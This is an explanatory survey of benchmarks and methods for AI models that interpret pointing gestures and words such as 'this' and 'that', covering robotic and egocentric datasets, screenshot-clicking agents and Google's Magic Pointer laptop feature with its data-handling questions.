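For *YouRefIt*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to film themselves in places such as kitchens and offices, pointing at objects and describing them to an imagined person behind the camera. After each reference, the workers tapped the object so the researchers would know which one they had meant. The descriptions in the 4,195 clips average under four words, compared with more than eight in a similar dataset without gestures.

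In the main test, a model receives the worker's sentence and one frame of the worker holding the gesture still, and has to draw a box around the object. The score is the area that the model's box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 50%, a common pass mark. A box around the neighbouring cup usually scores zero.

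With a pass mark of 50%, Chen and colleagues' best model found 40.5% of the objects and people found 85.8%. With a pass mark of 75%, people found 53.3%, because drawing a box that precisely is hard, especially around a small object. Strict pass marks are therefore a weaker measure of whether a model chose the right thing.

To measure how much the gesture helped, the researchers used software to erase the people from the images and fill in the background. An existing model trained on the edited images found 25.7% of the objects, compared with 34.9% when the images included the person. Their own model's score fell from 40.5% to 30.6% when it received no words.

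Later models did much better. An early one, the Touch-Line Transformer (2022), used the line from the eye through the fingertip, which Herbort and Kunde had found people use when they point. According to *AD-DINO* (2024), this improved accuracy, but neither the eye line nor the arm line works well at close range, where people adapt their arm posture to the available space. *AD-DINO* therefore uses a line that can vary with the situation. By October 2026, Li, Zhong and colleagues had reached 77.6% on YouRefIt with the 50% pass mark (*Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding*, 2026), although evaluation methods differ between papers.

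A box on a photograph doesn't show how far a robot is from the object. In *Ges3ViG*, Mane, Sen and colleagues (2025) built a three-dimensional test from existing 3D scans of rooms that came with written descriptions of objects. They added computer-generated people pointing at those objects. Their model was about 9% more accurate than models that used only the descriptions.

That model extends a line from the shoulder through the fingertip. *GVT3D* (Shah, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) replaced this fixed line with a direction learned from the positions of the shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingertip, and let the gesture and the words influence each other before the model scored any object. Accuracy on the same dataset rose by about 8%. Some of this gain could come from learning how the software poses its artificial people, so a test with a real robot is useful. In 30 new scenes, a faster version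 of the new model led the robot to the right object 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the older one, a difference of about four scenes.

### EgoPoint-Bench

Smart glasses record pointing from the pointer's own viewpoint. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, tested models on such images with EgoPoint-Bench, which has 10,567 simulated items and 1,162 real ones. They made the simulated items roughly as follows:

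1. The program chooses an object in one of 1,838 virtual scenes and places an imaginary wearer nearby, usually within 3 m, with the camera facing the object.
2. It adds a hand in the lower part of the view and turns it until the index finger points at the object.
3. It extends a ray from the fingertip and discards the image if anything blocks the ray before it reaches the object.
4. An AI model writes a question and answer. It receives the object's name and sees a red box around the object, which the tested models do not see. When people checked the test questions, they found and corrected errors in about 3%.

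For the real items, eight volunteers wore smart glasses in shops, homes, streets and zoos. They pointed at things that interested them, named each one, and described it or asked a question about it.

The questions are about the object's appearance, purpose or location, or the writing on it. Some are trick questions, for example about a part the object doesn't have. Most questions are multiple-choice or true/false, so random guessing scores about 30%. Another AI model grades the answers to open questions.

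Li, Gao and colleagues also trained several of the models further, using only simulated items. These versions appear as "tuned" in the table.

| | Simulated | Real | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 31.1% | 28.9% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8% | 66.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 72.0% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2% | 71.8% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
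| Qwen3-VL-8B, tuned | 81.4% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3% | 64.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, tuned | 82.2% | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

The overall column makes tuning look more useful than it probably is, because about five-eighths of the test items are simulated. Tuning improved the 32B model by 24 points on simulated images but by less than 8 on real ones. On real images, neither tuned model beat Gemini 3 Pro, which had no special training. The smaller Qwen model still gained 14 points on real images and caught up with Gemini.

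Li, Gao and colleagues say the gains are smaller because real pointing and real backgrounds are more complicated than the simulation. The tuned models may also have learned a shortcut. The simulated camera faces the target, with small random shifts, so the target is usually near the middle of the image. A tuned model could score well by favouring whatever is in the middle, and the researchers do not report how well that strategy alone would score. It would also work to some extent on real images, since people usually face what they point at.

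The untuned scores come from models that newer ones have replaced, so they probably understate what current models can do. But in Lu and colleagues' tests of MIGU, even the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse when no separate program calculated the finger's direction.

### Which mistakes the models made

Li, Gao and colleagues sorted 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B into three types. In some, the model chose something close to the finger instead of following its direction. In others, it ignored the gesture and chose something eye-catching or far from the hand. In the rest, it found the right object but reasoned wrongly about it. In most of the errors, the model chose the wrong object.

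In one real example, a volunteer pointed at a white jacket, but in the image the finger seemed closer to a brown one. Both untuned models answered incorrectly, and the tuned Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly. In each group, the tuned model corrected between 57% and 72% of the errors. These percentages somewhat overstate the improvement, because they leave out questions that were answered correctly before tuning and incorrectly after it, and because even random guessing would correct some errors.

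The questions also refer to the object in three ways. The most explicit mention the gesture ("the object I am pointing at"), others mention only a place ("that thing over there"), and the vaguest use only a word such as "this". Gemini 3 Pro did no better with the explicit wording than with "this". On simulated images it scored 51% with the explicit wording and 60% with "this", and on real images it scored 73% with both.

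This doesn't prove that mentioning the gesture is useless, because each simulated object appears in only one question. The three wordings therefore come with different objects and different questions. Asking about the same object with all three wordings would be a fairer test.

### Who decides what the finger meant

In the simulated half of EgoPoint-Bench, the correct answer is whatever the ray from the finger reaches. Nobody is pointing, so there is no intention that could differ from the gesture. In the real half, the correct answer is the thing the volunteer named aloud. A volunteer who named one jar but pointed slightly toward the next would still have meant the jar they named. An assistant in a pair of glasses also needs to find the named jar, even if the word "that" strictly refers to the other one.

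A name does not always identify the object, since "jar" fits every jar on a shelf of identical ones. The annotators therefore consulted the people who had made the recordings before drawing a box around the target.

The simulated half also contains no careless pointing, because the program aims every finger exactly. Adding small random shifts, as Guo and colleagues did when training GesVLA, might make it better training data for real images.

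Simulated and real images may also differ more subtly, in where the fingertip appears relative to the target. People tend to line up the fingertip with the target in their own view, so a camera close to their eyes should see the target at the fingertip or just beyond it, even if the finger is angled elsewhere. The simulator keeps the hand low in the view and angles the finger toward the target, so the fingertip and target can be far apart in the image. Choosing the object nearest the fingertip would then be a bad strategy on simulated images but often a decent one on real images.

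This could help explain why Gemini 3 Pro did 16 points better on the real half. But the questions and scenes also differ between the halves, and the jacket example shows that the nearest thing can be the wrong answer in real images too. People did equally well on both halves, so any mismatch was too small to confuse them.

### Finding the target from the wearer's or the robot's viewpoint

A model that picks the wrong cup can still answer "What colour is this?" correctly if both cups are white. Asking it to draw a box around the object avoids this problem. *Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoPoint-Ground, a dataset of 15,338 first-person images made for this purpose. Almost two-thirds of the images contain at least two objects of the same kind.

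Only 39% of the images are photographs of people actually pointing. Software generated or edited the rest, and people then checked them and marked the targets. For the generated or edited images, the correct answer is what a viewer thinks the hand is pointing at, not a target determined from a measured ray or from what someone meant to point at.

The model receives the image, a box around the pointing hand, and a vague phrase such as "that boy". On the real photographs, with a 50% pass mark, the best existing model found 70.1% of the targets and people found 91.8%. Li, Liu and colleagues reached 81.8% by having a model reason in steps. The model estimates which way the hand points, projects a ray in that direction, discards objects away from the ray, and compares the rest with the phrase. Unlike MIGU, it can also reject every candidate.

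Later in 2026, Li, Zhong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, that came close to human accuracy on this dataset. The model was trained to work out where the finger is and which way it points, then what the target looks like, before drawing a box around the target. It found 87.8% of the targets, compared with 90.9% for people and 83.9% for the same model with ordinary training. The percentages suggest a test of 180 images, in which case the model found only seven more targets with the special training than with ordinary training.

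The average also does not show how poorly the model does when objects look alike. On a harder set of such scenes, the same model found only 45.8% of the targets. A robot choosing between two similar cups faces this kind of scene.

Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. Without tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B found about 70% of the targets in the original tests and 53% in the later ones. One likely reason is that the model received the hand's location in the original tests but had to find the hand itself in the later ones.

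A robot usually sees the person from the front or the side. In *Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Islam, Gladstone and colleagues recorded such views with a depth camera on a wheeled robot that a researcher drove by remote control. The 66 participants wore eye-tracking glasses and referred to objects in a laboratory, in homes and outdoors. The dataset, Refer360, contains 13,990 interactions. Participants could describe objects from their own point of view or the robot's, as in "the box to my right" and "the box to your left".

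The best model found 37% of the targets with a pass mark of only 25%, and 15% with a pass mark of 50%. These figures are weak evidence about current VLMs, because Islam and colleagues tested older and much smaller models, such as CLIP and ViLT. Their survey is more informative. Of the 65 participants whose answers they counted, 63 preferred combining words with gestures, two preferred words alone, and nobody preferred gestures alone. A test that removes the words is useful for measuring what the gesture contributes, but people would not choose to instruct a robot that way.

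### Several gestures in a row

"Put that there" needs two gestures in the right order, and a longer request may need five or six. *WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with videos of people at a table. The model watches a video, reads an instruction, and writes a plan for which objects to move and where. The benchmark has 3,000 items in 14 kinds of task. In one, the person uses only gestures to show which objects should go where.

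In this test, a language model wrote each filming guide along with the goal the robot should reach, which serves as the correct answer. A person then acted out the guide, and the researchers kept the take that followed it most clearly. On the gesture task, people wrote a successful plan 93.3% of the time, compared with 21.0% for GPT-5.4 and 18.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Another task is difficult because objects can move after the person has indicated them. Suppose someone picks up one of two identical milk cartons and puts it down again, and the instruction then refers to "the other one". The robot starts from the final scene, where the cartons look the same, so it has to identify which one the person handled.

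Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-anchored interaction evidence*, designed a method for these two tasks:

1. The program finds every object in the last frame and matches it to a list of objects and their approximate positions, which the benchmark provides.
2. It follows each object backwards through the video, so it still knows which carton is which after someone has moved one.
3. In each frame, it measures where the hands and forearms are relative to each object and possible destination. A small neural network scores how strongly the person seems to be indicating each one.
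4. For the gesture task, it looks for the highest-scoring sequence that fits a fixed pattern of one or more objects followed by a destination, which may repeat.

Pointing at a carton, a box and then a tray therefore means that both the carton and the box go on the tray. The network learned from the goals alone, so nobody had to label the gestures in the training videos.

The table compares the method with Qwen3-VL-32B on 455 requests. "Success" means that everything the person wanted moved ended up in the right place. "Strict" also requires the plan to leave everything else alone.

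| | Gesture task: success | Strict | Choosing among similar objects: success | Strict | Both tasks: success | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, from the video | 22.6% | 4.6% | 31.2% | 23.5% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Tracking with hand-written scoring rules | 2.6% | 2.6% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 44.2% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, given the learned scores with an explanation | 35.9% | 12.3% | 73.5% | 68.5% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
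| Full method | 42.6% | 16.9% | 80.4% | 74.2% | 64.2% | 49.7% |

Most of the rise from 27.5% to 64.2% comes from the task of choosing among similar objects. Tracking the objects solves much of that task, even without a trained network. The same Qwen model also does far better when it receives the tracking results as text, so its main problem was losing track of the objects rather than writing the plan.

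Gestures are harder. The full method got only 16.9% of these plans strictly right, and 62% of the plans moved at least one object that should have stayed put. The ordinary success score does not count these extra moves, although a user would probably notice them.

Destinations caused many errors too. When the method had picked the right object, it chose the right destination in 214 of 327 cases. In 55 cases it confused the tray with the basket, because when a person behind the table reaches over to point down at the tray, their fingertip can appear over the basket in the image. Xiao and colleagues asked two VLMs to check 124 uncertain destinations. Each model changed more than 50, but the number of correct destinations rose by only two with one model and one with the other. A depth measurement or a second camera would probably help more than having another model check the same image.

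Unlike Qwen, the new method was trained on other videos from the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage. But training alone doesn't explain the result. A simpler network with the same training goals, but without the pattern of objects and destinations, succeeded on only 19.7% of the gesture requests.

A program checked these plans by updating a list of where each object would be and comparing it with the goal. No robot carried them out. When Li, Zhang and colleagues gave correct plans to π0.5, the best robot controller they tested, it completed only 21.5% of the tasks in simulation. A robot using Xiao and colleagues' method would therefore succeed much less than 64.2% of the time unless its controller were much better than π0.5.

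### What the recordings leave out

Tests on still images skip the problem of deciding when a person is pointing. Chen and colleagues chose frames in which the worker held a steady pose, and EgoPoint-Bench used software to pick out the sharpest frames. In a live conversation, the robot would have to find such a moment itself. Chen and colleagues also tested this with video. Their most accurate detector found only 38% of the frames that showed the held gesture, and only 57% of the frames it picked out showed it.

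Multiple-choice questions make the task easier by listing the possibilities. On EgoPoint-Bench questions about an object's basic properties, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% with four options and 33% when it had to answer in its own words. Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. If the model guessed at random on every question it couldn't otherwise answer, a score of 60% would mean that it could answer 47% without guessing, which is still well above 33%. The options may have helped it find the right object, or the open questions may have been harder.

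None of these tests lets the model ask a question. The recordings also contain fewer unclear requests than ordinary conversation probably does, because Chen and colleagues told their workers to avoid ambiguity and WatchAct's actors followed a script. Xiao and colleagues' method assumes that nobody points at something and then changes their mind. A live speaker who sees the robot reach for the wrong cup can say "no, the other one" and point again, but someone talking to a camera can't see how the robot responds.

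Chen and colleagues suggested extending their test to dialogues, because even people could not always resolve a reference from a single sentence and gesture. Scoring usually rewards guessing over asking. Xiao and colleagues told the VLMs that an empty answer counts as a failure, so a model that cannot tell two cartons apart does best to pick one. Their method gives each plan a confidence score, but even among the 20% of gesture plans with the highest confidence, only a third were strictly correct. A robot that asked for help only when this score was low would still make many mistakes.

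## Tests of computer-use agents on screenshots

Most tests of computer-use agents don't include a person. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "click the blue submit button", and has to give a point inside that button. It can fail by clicking just outside the right button or by clicking the wrong one. The tests catch both mistakes when the instruction describes the button, but they reveal little about how an agent would respond to "click this".

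### From a request to a click

Suppose someone with a screen 3840 pixels wide and 2160 high says "close that window". With the desktop tools that AI companies offer developers, the agent would respond roughly as follows:

1. The developer's program takes a screenshot, shrinks it if necessary, and sends it to the model with the request and the conversation so far.
2. The model decides which window the user means and looks for the control that closes it, usually a small cross in a corner.
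3. The model returns a click as a pair of coordinates. Anthropic has its models count in pixels of the screenshot they received. Google's models use a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, according to Browserless, which hosts browsers for agents.
4. The program converts the coordinates into a position on the real screen, clicks there and sends back a new screenshot.

A mistake in step 4 can cause a larger miss than the model's own errors. If the screen is three times as wide as the screenshot and the program doesn't convert the coordinates, a click meant for the middle of the screen lands a sixth of the way across from the left edge.

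The model doesn't always see the result of one action before choosing the next. Claude can return a click, text to type and a request for a screenshot all at once. The program that carries out these actions stops if one fails, but a click on the wrong field doesn't register as a failure. The program would type the text into that field before the model received another screenshot.

### What shrinking does to a small button

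Shrinking the 3840-pixel-wide screen to a width of 1280 pixels makes a 24-pixel-wide button 8 pixels wide. If the model's click is 5 pixels from the button's middle in the smaller picture, it lands 15 pixels from the middle on the real screen. The button's edge is only 12 pixels from its middle, so the click misses. On a full-size screenshot, a click 5 pixels from the middle would have hit the button.

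These sizes are realistic. Anthropic suggests 1280 by 720 pixels for general desktop tasks. *RankGround* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median icon in ScreenSpot-Pro, a common test of clicking in professional software, measures 26 by 24 pixels.

Newer models accept larger pictures. Current Claude models take screenshots up to 2576 pixels wide, which would leave the button about 16 pixels across. A 5-pixel error in the picture would then be about 7 pixels on the screen, and the click would hit the button. OpenAI recommends full-resolution screenshots of up to 10.24 million pixels because they make clicks more accurate. The screen in the example has 8.3 million pixels, so the program wouldn't need to shrink the screenshot. But larger pictures cost more to process.

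The model's error may also change with the screenshot's size. *ToolTok* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing agents on screenshots of different sizes and shapes. Both did best when the screenshots resembled those they were trained on and got substantially worse as the difference grew. A larger screenshot may therefore not help a model trained on small ones.

Claude's desktop tool also has a zoom command, which captures part of the screen at full resolution. Zooming helps the model recognise a tiny icon, but the model still has to give the icon's position in pixels of the original screenshot.

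### Pixels, the accessibility tree and numbered marks

An agent that can read the accessibility tree often doesn't have to choose coordinates for a click. In Anthropic's browser tool, the tree is text that lists a reference for each control, such as "ref_4" for the search button. The model asks for a click on "ref_4" and the program finds the button. The button's size no longer matters, and the reference still works if the layout shifts. The developers of Playwright, a tool for automating browsers, give a similar reason for preferring references to coordinates. After a substantial change to the page, though, the model has to read the tree again.

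The tree also often contains nothing useful about drawings, embedded video or a remote desktop shown inside a web page, and Anthropic recommends coordinates for these. Outside the browser, the tree can be unwieldy. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex reads the trees of Mac apps, and MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* describes the result as a lot of text, sometimes deeply nested.

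With numbered marks, software finds the controls in a screenshot and draws a number on each, and the model answers with a number instead of coordinates. The model can't choose a control that the software missed, and the numbers may cover icons on a crowded screen.

*GoClick* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compared numbered marks with a pair of models, a large one that described the target and a small one that found its coordinates. The pair completed substantially more steps correctly. The large models included GPT-4o, from 2024, so this is weak evidence about what would work best with current models.

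The choice of format makes little difference for "close that window". If three windows are open, the agent gets three crosses in the screenshot, three close buttons in the accessibility tree, or three numbered marks, and none of these shows which window the user means.

Apple's ReALM (2024) is an earlier attempt to resolve references to things on a screen. It gave a language model a text list of the items there and had it choose the one the user meant. The list is enough for "call that number" if the screen shows only one phone number, but the model needs some other clue if there are three.

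### Which of three windows?

Suppose the three windows are a spreadsheet, a web browser and an email program. The user has been typing in the spreadsheet, and their mouse pointer is over the browser. If the agent had to guess, and each window was equally likely to be the one the user meant, it would close the right one a third of the time, however accurately it clicked.

Current agents receive only some of the computer's information that could help them work out what a user is pointing at. The desktop tools from Anthropic and OpenAI give them the request, the screenshots and the earlier conversation. None of the 17 commands in Anthropic's tool returns the active window, the keyboard focus or the selected text.

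Google's agents receive similar inputs. *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) listed them as the request, a screenshot and recent actions. Google shut that model down in July 2026. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* reported that its successors can operate desktops and phones as well as browsers. According to Google's current documentation, the program still sends the model a new screenshot and the current web address after each action.

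| Clue | What it would contribute | Do these desktop agents receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Active window | The spreadsheet is a good guess for "this window" but a weaker one for "that window" | Only if the screenshot shows it, for example by a darker title bar |
| Keyboard focus | Shows which cell or field the user is in, which helps more with "clear this" | Only if an outline or text cursor is visible |
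| Selected text | Usually settles "translate this", but is weak evidence about which window to close | Only if the highlighting is visible |
| Previous turn | Favours the email program if the user has just asked about an email | Yes |
| User's pointer | Favours the browser | Not as a record of where the user was pointing when they spoke |

Browser tools provide slightly more information. Anthropic's and OpenAI's both list the open tabs and mark the active one, so an agent could work out which tab "close this tab" refers to without examining the screenshot. A developer could also add information. For example, Anthropic's browser tool has an optional command that runs code in the page, which could look up the selected text.

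Asking the agent for something can destroy these clues. A user who clicks a chat box to type "close that window" makes the chat window active and moves the pointer away from the browser. The program would have to remember which window was active before and where the pointer was.

A keyboard shortcut avoids this. In Codex's Appshots feature, pressing both Command keys on a Mac sends the active window to the assistant, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI Appshots turn any Mac window into context for Codex*. Codex receives a picture of the window and its text, often including text the user would have to scroll to see. This makes clear which window the user means by "this window", provided they want the active one. It wouldn't help if they meant the browser behind the spreadsheet. The commercial assistants that use the pointer are better suited to that case.

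### How well models find a described control

ScreenSpot-Pro contains 1,581 tasks from 23 professional applications. Each task has a screenshot, an instruction and a box around the correct control, and any point inside the box counts as correct. This scoring is looser than in the tests on photographs, where the model has to draw the box itself, but the targets are tiny. The median icon takes up about a seven-thousandth of the screenshot.

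In *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their system, GUI-Cursor, with earlier models. Fan and colleagues later tested RankGround on the same tasks. In the table, "7B" means a model has seven billion parameters.

| System | Correct clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 1.1% | Zhao and colleagues |
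| UI-TARS-72B | 38.1% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GTA1-7B | 50.1% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GUI-Cursor-7B | 58.1% | Zhao and colleagues |
| RankGround with a 2B model | 64.7% | Fan and colleagues |
| RankGround with an 8B model | 71.0% | Fan and colleagues |

SeeClick dates from 2024, so progress has been fast. Larger models don't always score higher, as UI-TARS-72B scored lower than much smaller systems. RankGround's 8B version fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The largest commercial models may do better than any of these.

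Icons are generally harder to find than text. One version of GUI-Cursor found 73.3% of the text targets but only 29.3% of the icons. Another, built on a model that had already learned to operate software, found 62.5% of the text targets and 50.8% of the icons. Their averages are similar, at 56.5% and 58.1%, but the second version would be noticeably better for a user who mostly clicks on toolbar icons.

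These scores are for single clicks. If an agent got 71% of its clicks right and its errors were independent, it would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. Agents should do better on real tasks, because many controls are larger than the test targets and the agent can often notice a mistake in the next screenshot.

OSWorld-G sorts its tasks by what they require, such as matching text, recognising an icon or understanding the layout. It also includes instructions that the agent should refuse because nothing on the screen fits them. Early models almost never refused. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, UI-TARS-1.5-7B got 61.9% of all tasks right but none of the refusal tasks, and Jedi-7B got 7.4% of the refusal tasks right.

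Refusing is useful when the target is missing, but "close that window" is ambiguous because it could refer to any of three windows. An agent could learn to refuse every impossible instruction in OSWorld-G without learning to ask which target the user means.

Another test, UI-Vision, groups instructions by how they identify the target. UI-TARS-1.5-7B got 22.9% of basic instructions right and 26.1% of those that describe what a control does, but only 6.6% of those that describe spatial relations. The low spatial score matters for users who can't point, because a phrase like "the one to the left of the chart" is an obvious substitute for pointing.

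### Zooming, moving a cursor and looking again

RankGround tries to reduce the damage from shrinking. In its standard arrangement it works roughly as follows:

1. The program cuts the screenshot into nine overlapping pieces, each covering a quarter of the screen.
2. A small model scores each piece for how likely it is to contain the target.
3. The program enlarges the piece with the highest score.
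4. A larger model finds the target in that piece, and the program converts its answer back to a position on the full screen.

In the example, each piece would be 1920 pixels wide. Shrunk to a width of 1280, it would show the 24-pixel button at 16 pixels instead of 8, and a 5-pixel error would become 7.5 pixels on the screen, small enough to hit the button. The pieces overlap so that a button on the edge of one usually lies well inside another. In ScreenSpot-Pro, 99.75% of targets fit entirely inside at least one piece.

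Fan and colleagues tested six models with and without RankGround. The models scored 12 to 19 percentage points higher with it than when given the whole screenshot. Scoring the pieces of the screenshot took about 0.15 seconds. MVP, an older method that has the large model examine several pieces and combines its answers, took 2.3 to 4.6 seconds per click and was less accurate on average. But if RankGround's small model picks a piece that doesn't contain the target, the large model cannot find it.

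GUI-Cursor instead checks where its cursor has landed. The program draws a cursor in the middle of the screenshot, and the model outputs a new position for it. The program then shows the cursor in that position, and the model either moves it again or stops. On a large screen, after the first move, the model works on a smaller area around the cursor at full resolution. In the example, the updated image would show the cursor 3 pixels outside the button, and the model could correct it.

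Zhao and colleagues trained the model by trial and error, with a reward for ending on or near the target. They subtracted points if the model stopped outside the target, moved off the target after reaching it, ended farther from the target than its first guess, or returned to the same spot. Without such penalties, the model could learn to stop at once and ignore the picture. The trained model needed no more than two steps in 95% of cases. It scored 8 points higher than GTA1, an earlier method trained on the same base model with eight times as many examples.

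Training with the cursor seems to give the model a spatial skill it lacked. Zhao and colleagues showed models a cursor and a box on a plain background and asked where one was relative to the other. Even a strong model did poorly before the training and better afterwards, although the training had not included this task.

*LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check. The model proposes a target, and the program draws a red dot in its centre and returns a close-up of the surrounding 512 by 512 pixels. The model then confirms the target, proposes another, or marks the instruction as not fitting the screen.

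Telling a model to look again does not reliably help without special training. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved clearly, but Qwen3-VL-8B got worse because it changed correct answers. After training on examples of good corrections and then by trial and error, the Qwen model scored 73.0% on OSWorld-G, compared with 51.3% for the original. It also gained 13.1 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 15.5 on UI-Vision. Some of these gains may come from the extra training itself rather than the second look.

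The cursor in GUI-Cursor and the red dot in LookAgain mark the model's own guess, not where the user is pointing. With three windows open, LookAgain could put its dot exactly on the browser's cross, confirm that the dot was on a close button, and close the browser when the user meant the email program. Only the user could catch that mistake, for example if the agent highlighted its target before acting.

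### Descriptions instead of "this" and "there"

The instructions in these tests mostly describe the target. Li and colleagues give typical examples in their GoClick paper, all of which are complete without a gesture: "the blue submit button", "the button at the top right", "the login field" and "the red close button in the settings menu".

Counting occurrences of "this" wouldn't be a good way to look for deixis. One GoClick training description reads "This element enables users to share content with others". It contains a demonstrative, but the element is identified by the rest of the sentence.

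The format of the tests also makes real demonstratives difficult to include. The model receives only a screenshot and an instruction, and exactly one control counts as correct. If three windows were open, "Close that window" would be unfair because the model would have no way to tell which one was meant. None of ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision supplies the user's pointer or gaze. A test that did would also have to record which window the user meant, since the pointer might be resting somewhere by accident.

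Anthropic's advice to developers reflects the same limitation. If Claude clicks the wrong control because an instruction is ambiguous, Anthropic recommends wording such as "the blue Submit button in the bottom-right". This is sensible, but it gives up the main convenience of Bolt's system, which let users say "that" instead of describing things.

"There" is also a problem because it often means an empty place. The Hunyuan AI Data Team's *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) uses an image generator to make artificial screenshots of desktops and browsers, and a language model to plan what an agent should do in them. The planner's instructions forbid targets such as "empty desktop area", "blank space beside X" and "somewhere below". A drag has to start on one visible thing and end on another, or at a well-defined spot such as the edge of the screen. If a task needs an empty place, the planner has to reinterpret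 the task using visible things.

Another model has to draw a box around every target to produce the correct coordinates, and an empty patch of desktop contains nothing to box. The resulting 79,266 training examples raised one model's average score on OSWorld, a test of complete desktop tasks, from 33.0% to 40.8%. But they would give the model little practice with "put the file there" when the user means an empty spot next to a folder.

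The agents' controls don't impose this restriction. Anthropic's desktop tool can drag from any point on the screen to any other, so an agent could drop the file on the empty spot if it knew the spot's coordinates, which the user's pointer would often provide.

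## Products and user studies in which people point at a screen

In May 2026, the AI research laboratory Google DeepMind presented a mouse pointer that shows an AI model what the user is pointing at. Baranes and Marchant (2026), in *Reimagining the mouse pointer for the AI era*, give "Fix this" and "Move that here" as examples of what people could say while using it. They want to solve a common annoyance with AI assistants, which is that users have to bring everything into the assistant's window because it is usually separate from the one they are working in.

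Baranes and Marchant set out four principles. The assistant should work in whatever program the user has open. It should pick up what is around the pointer, so that the user doesn't have to describe it. People should be able to say "this" and "that" to it, as they do to each other. It should treat the contents of the screen as dates, places and objects instead of pixels, so that a photo of a handwritten note could become a to-do list.

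The last principle relates to an old difficulty with pointing, which is that a pointer in the middle of a page may be on a word, a paragraph, a table and a window at once. Baranes and Marchant write that their experimental system identifies exactly which word, paragraph, part of an image or block of code the user needs help with. They don't explain how it chooses between a word and the paragraph around it, and they give no error rate.

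"Move that here" needs two pointer positions, so a program that read the pointer only at the end of the sentence would get the destination but not the object to move. It is unclear from the announcement when the system reads the pointer.

Google also released two public demonstrations, one for editing an image and one for finding places on a map. A writer for Chrome Unboxed followed the instructions in the image demonstration, which was "fine", then ignored them and turned a photo into a completely different one. The Decoder's *From Prompt to Pointer Engineering* predicts that the pointer will help mostly with short everyday requests, since complicated ones still need a precise description. Even a short request can need one, because pointing at a paragraph and saying "fix this" doesn't show whether the user wants better spelling or a different argument.

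### Magic Pointer on Googlebook laptops

Google built the idea into Googlebooks, a new line of laptops that went on sale in the United States on October 4, 2026, and called it Magic Pointer. A request goes roughly as follows:

1. The user wiggles the pointer or presses a keyboard shortcut.
2. The laptop works out which things on the screen the user can select, such as an email, an image or a block of text, and highlights them.
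3. The user selects one or more of them, and Magic Pointer suggests actions.
4. The user chooses a suggestion or makes a different request, and Google's Gemini model responds.

In its announcement, Google gives the example of pointing at a date in an email to set up a meeting. Another is selecting a picture of a living room and a picture of a couch to see them together.

The laptop uses the wiggle to detect when the user is pointing, much as Bolt's program used the word "there". But people also wiggle a pointer when they have lost sight of it, so they could start Magic Pointer by accident. Users can make the gesture less sensitive or turn it off, according to Priday's *I spent two hours with Googlebooks* (2026).

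Because the highlighting works like Bolt's white "x", I expect few requests to be about entirely the wrong email. The laptop seems more likely to highlight the wrong amount of text, such as a whole email when the user wants one sentence.

Alexander Kuscher, who runs laptop and tablet products at Google, has said that some employees in an internal test moved their pointers about a mile in a workday. This helped persuade the team that the pointer is a useful sign of where people are paying attention. Distance is weak evidence of that, since a pointer can travel a mile in a day and still spend most of the day motionless beside what the user is reading. Magic Pointer relies less on the pointer's position to show attention because the user has to start it and then select something.

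Before the release, Android Authority found the feature's instructions to Gemini in an early version of the app (*Magic Pointer app teardown uncovers how this Googlebook tool actually works*, 2026). Gemini was to look at a selected region of the screen, predict what the user wanted to do next, and suggest up to three actions of at most 45 characters each. Typical suggestions were to summarise an article or draft a reply. The instructions ruled out ordinary system actions, such as opening something in Chrome, so Gemini would probably not have suggested "close this window", though the released version may differ.

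The consequences of a wrong selection depend on the action. A summary of the wrong article wastes a few seconds, but Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Magic Pointer app listing offers an early look at Gemini on Googlebooks* that Google's promotional screenshots also include a "Buy now" suggestion for a picture of some plants.

### What leaves the laptop

An assistant that can identify what the user is pointing at also has access to some of what the user is reading. *Here's what Magic Pointer processes on your Googlebook* (Keverenge, 2026) summarises Kuscher's explanation, given in September, of how Google divides the processing between the laptop and the cloud. The laptop recognises that something is an email. If the user selects the email and asks whether it is spam, the selected content goes to a model in the cloud. Google says that Magic Pointer is inactive until the user starts it.

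This sends less data than some people had expected. In May, BGR's *Google's AI-Powered 'Magic Pointer' Is Its Latest Feature In A Frustrating Trend* said that wiggling the pointer brings up Gemini, which sees what the user sees.

The suggestions make the boundary less clear. In the early version of the app, Gemini wrote them as soon as the user selected a region, before the user had asked for anything. If Gemini ran in the cloud, selecting an email would have been enough to send it there. The text that Android Authority found doesn't show where the model ran. Kuscher's explanation, as Keverenge reports it, doesn't cover the suggestions or how long Google keeps what it receives. An email may also contain information about its sender, who has no control over how that information is handled.

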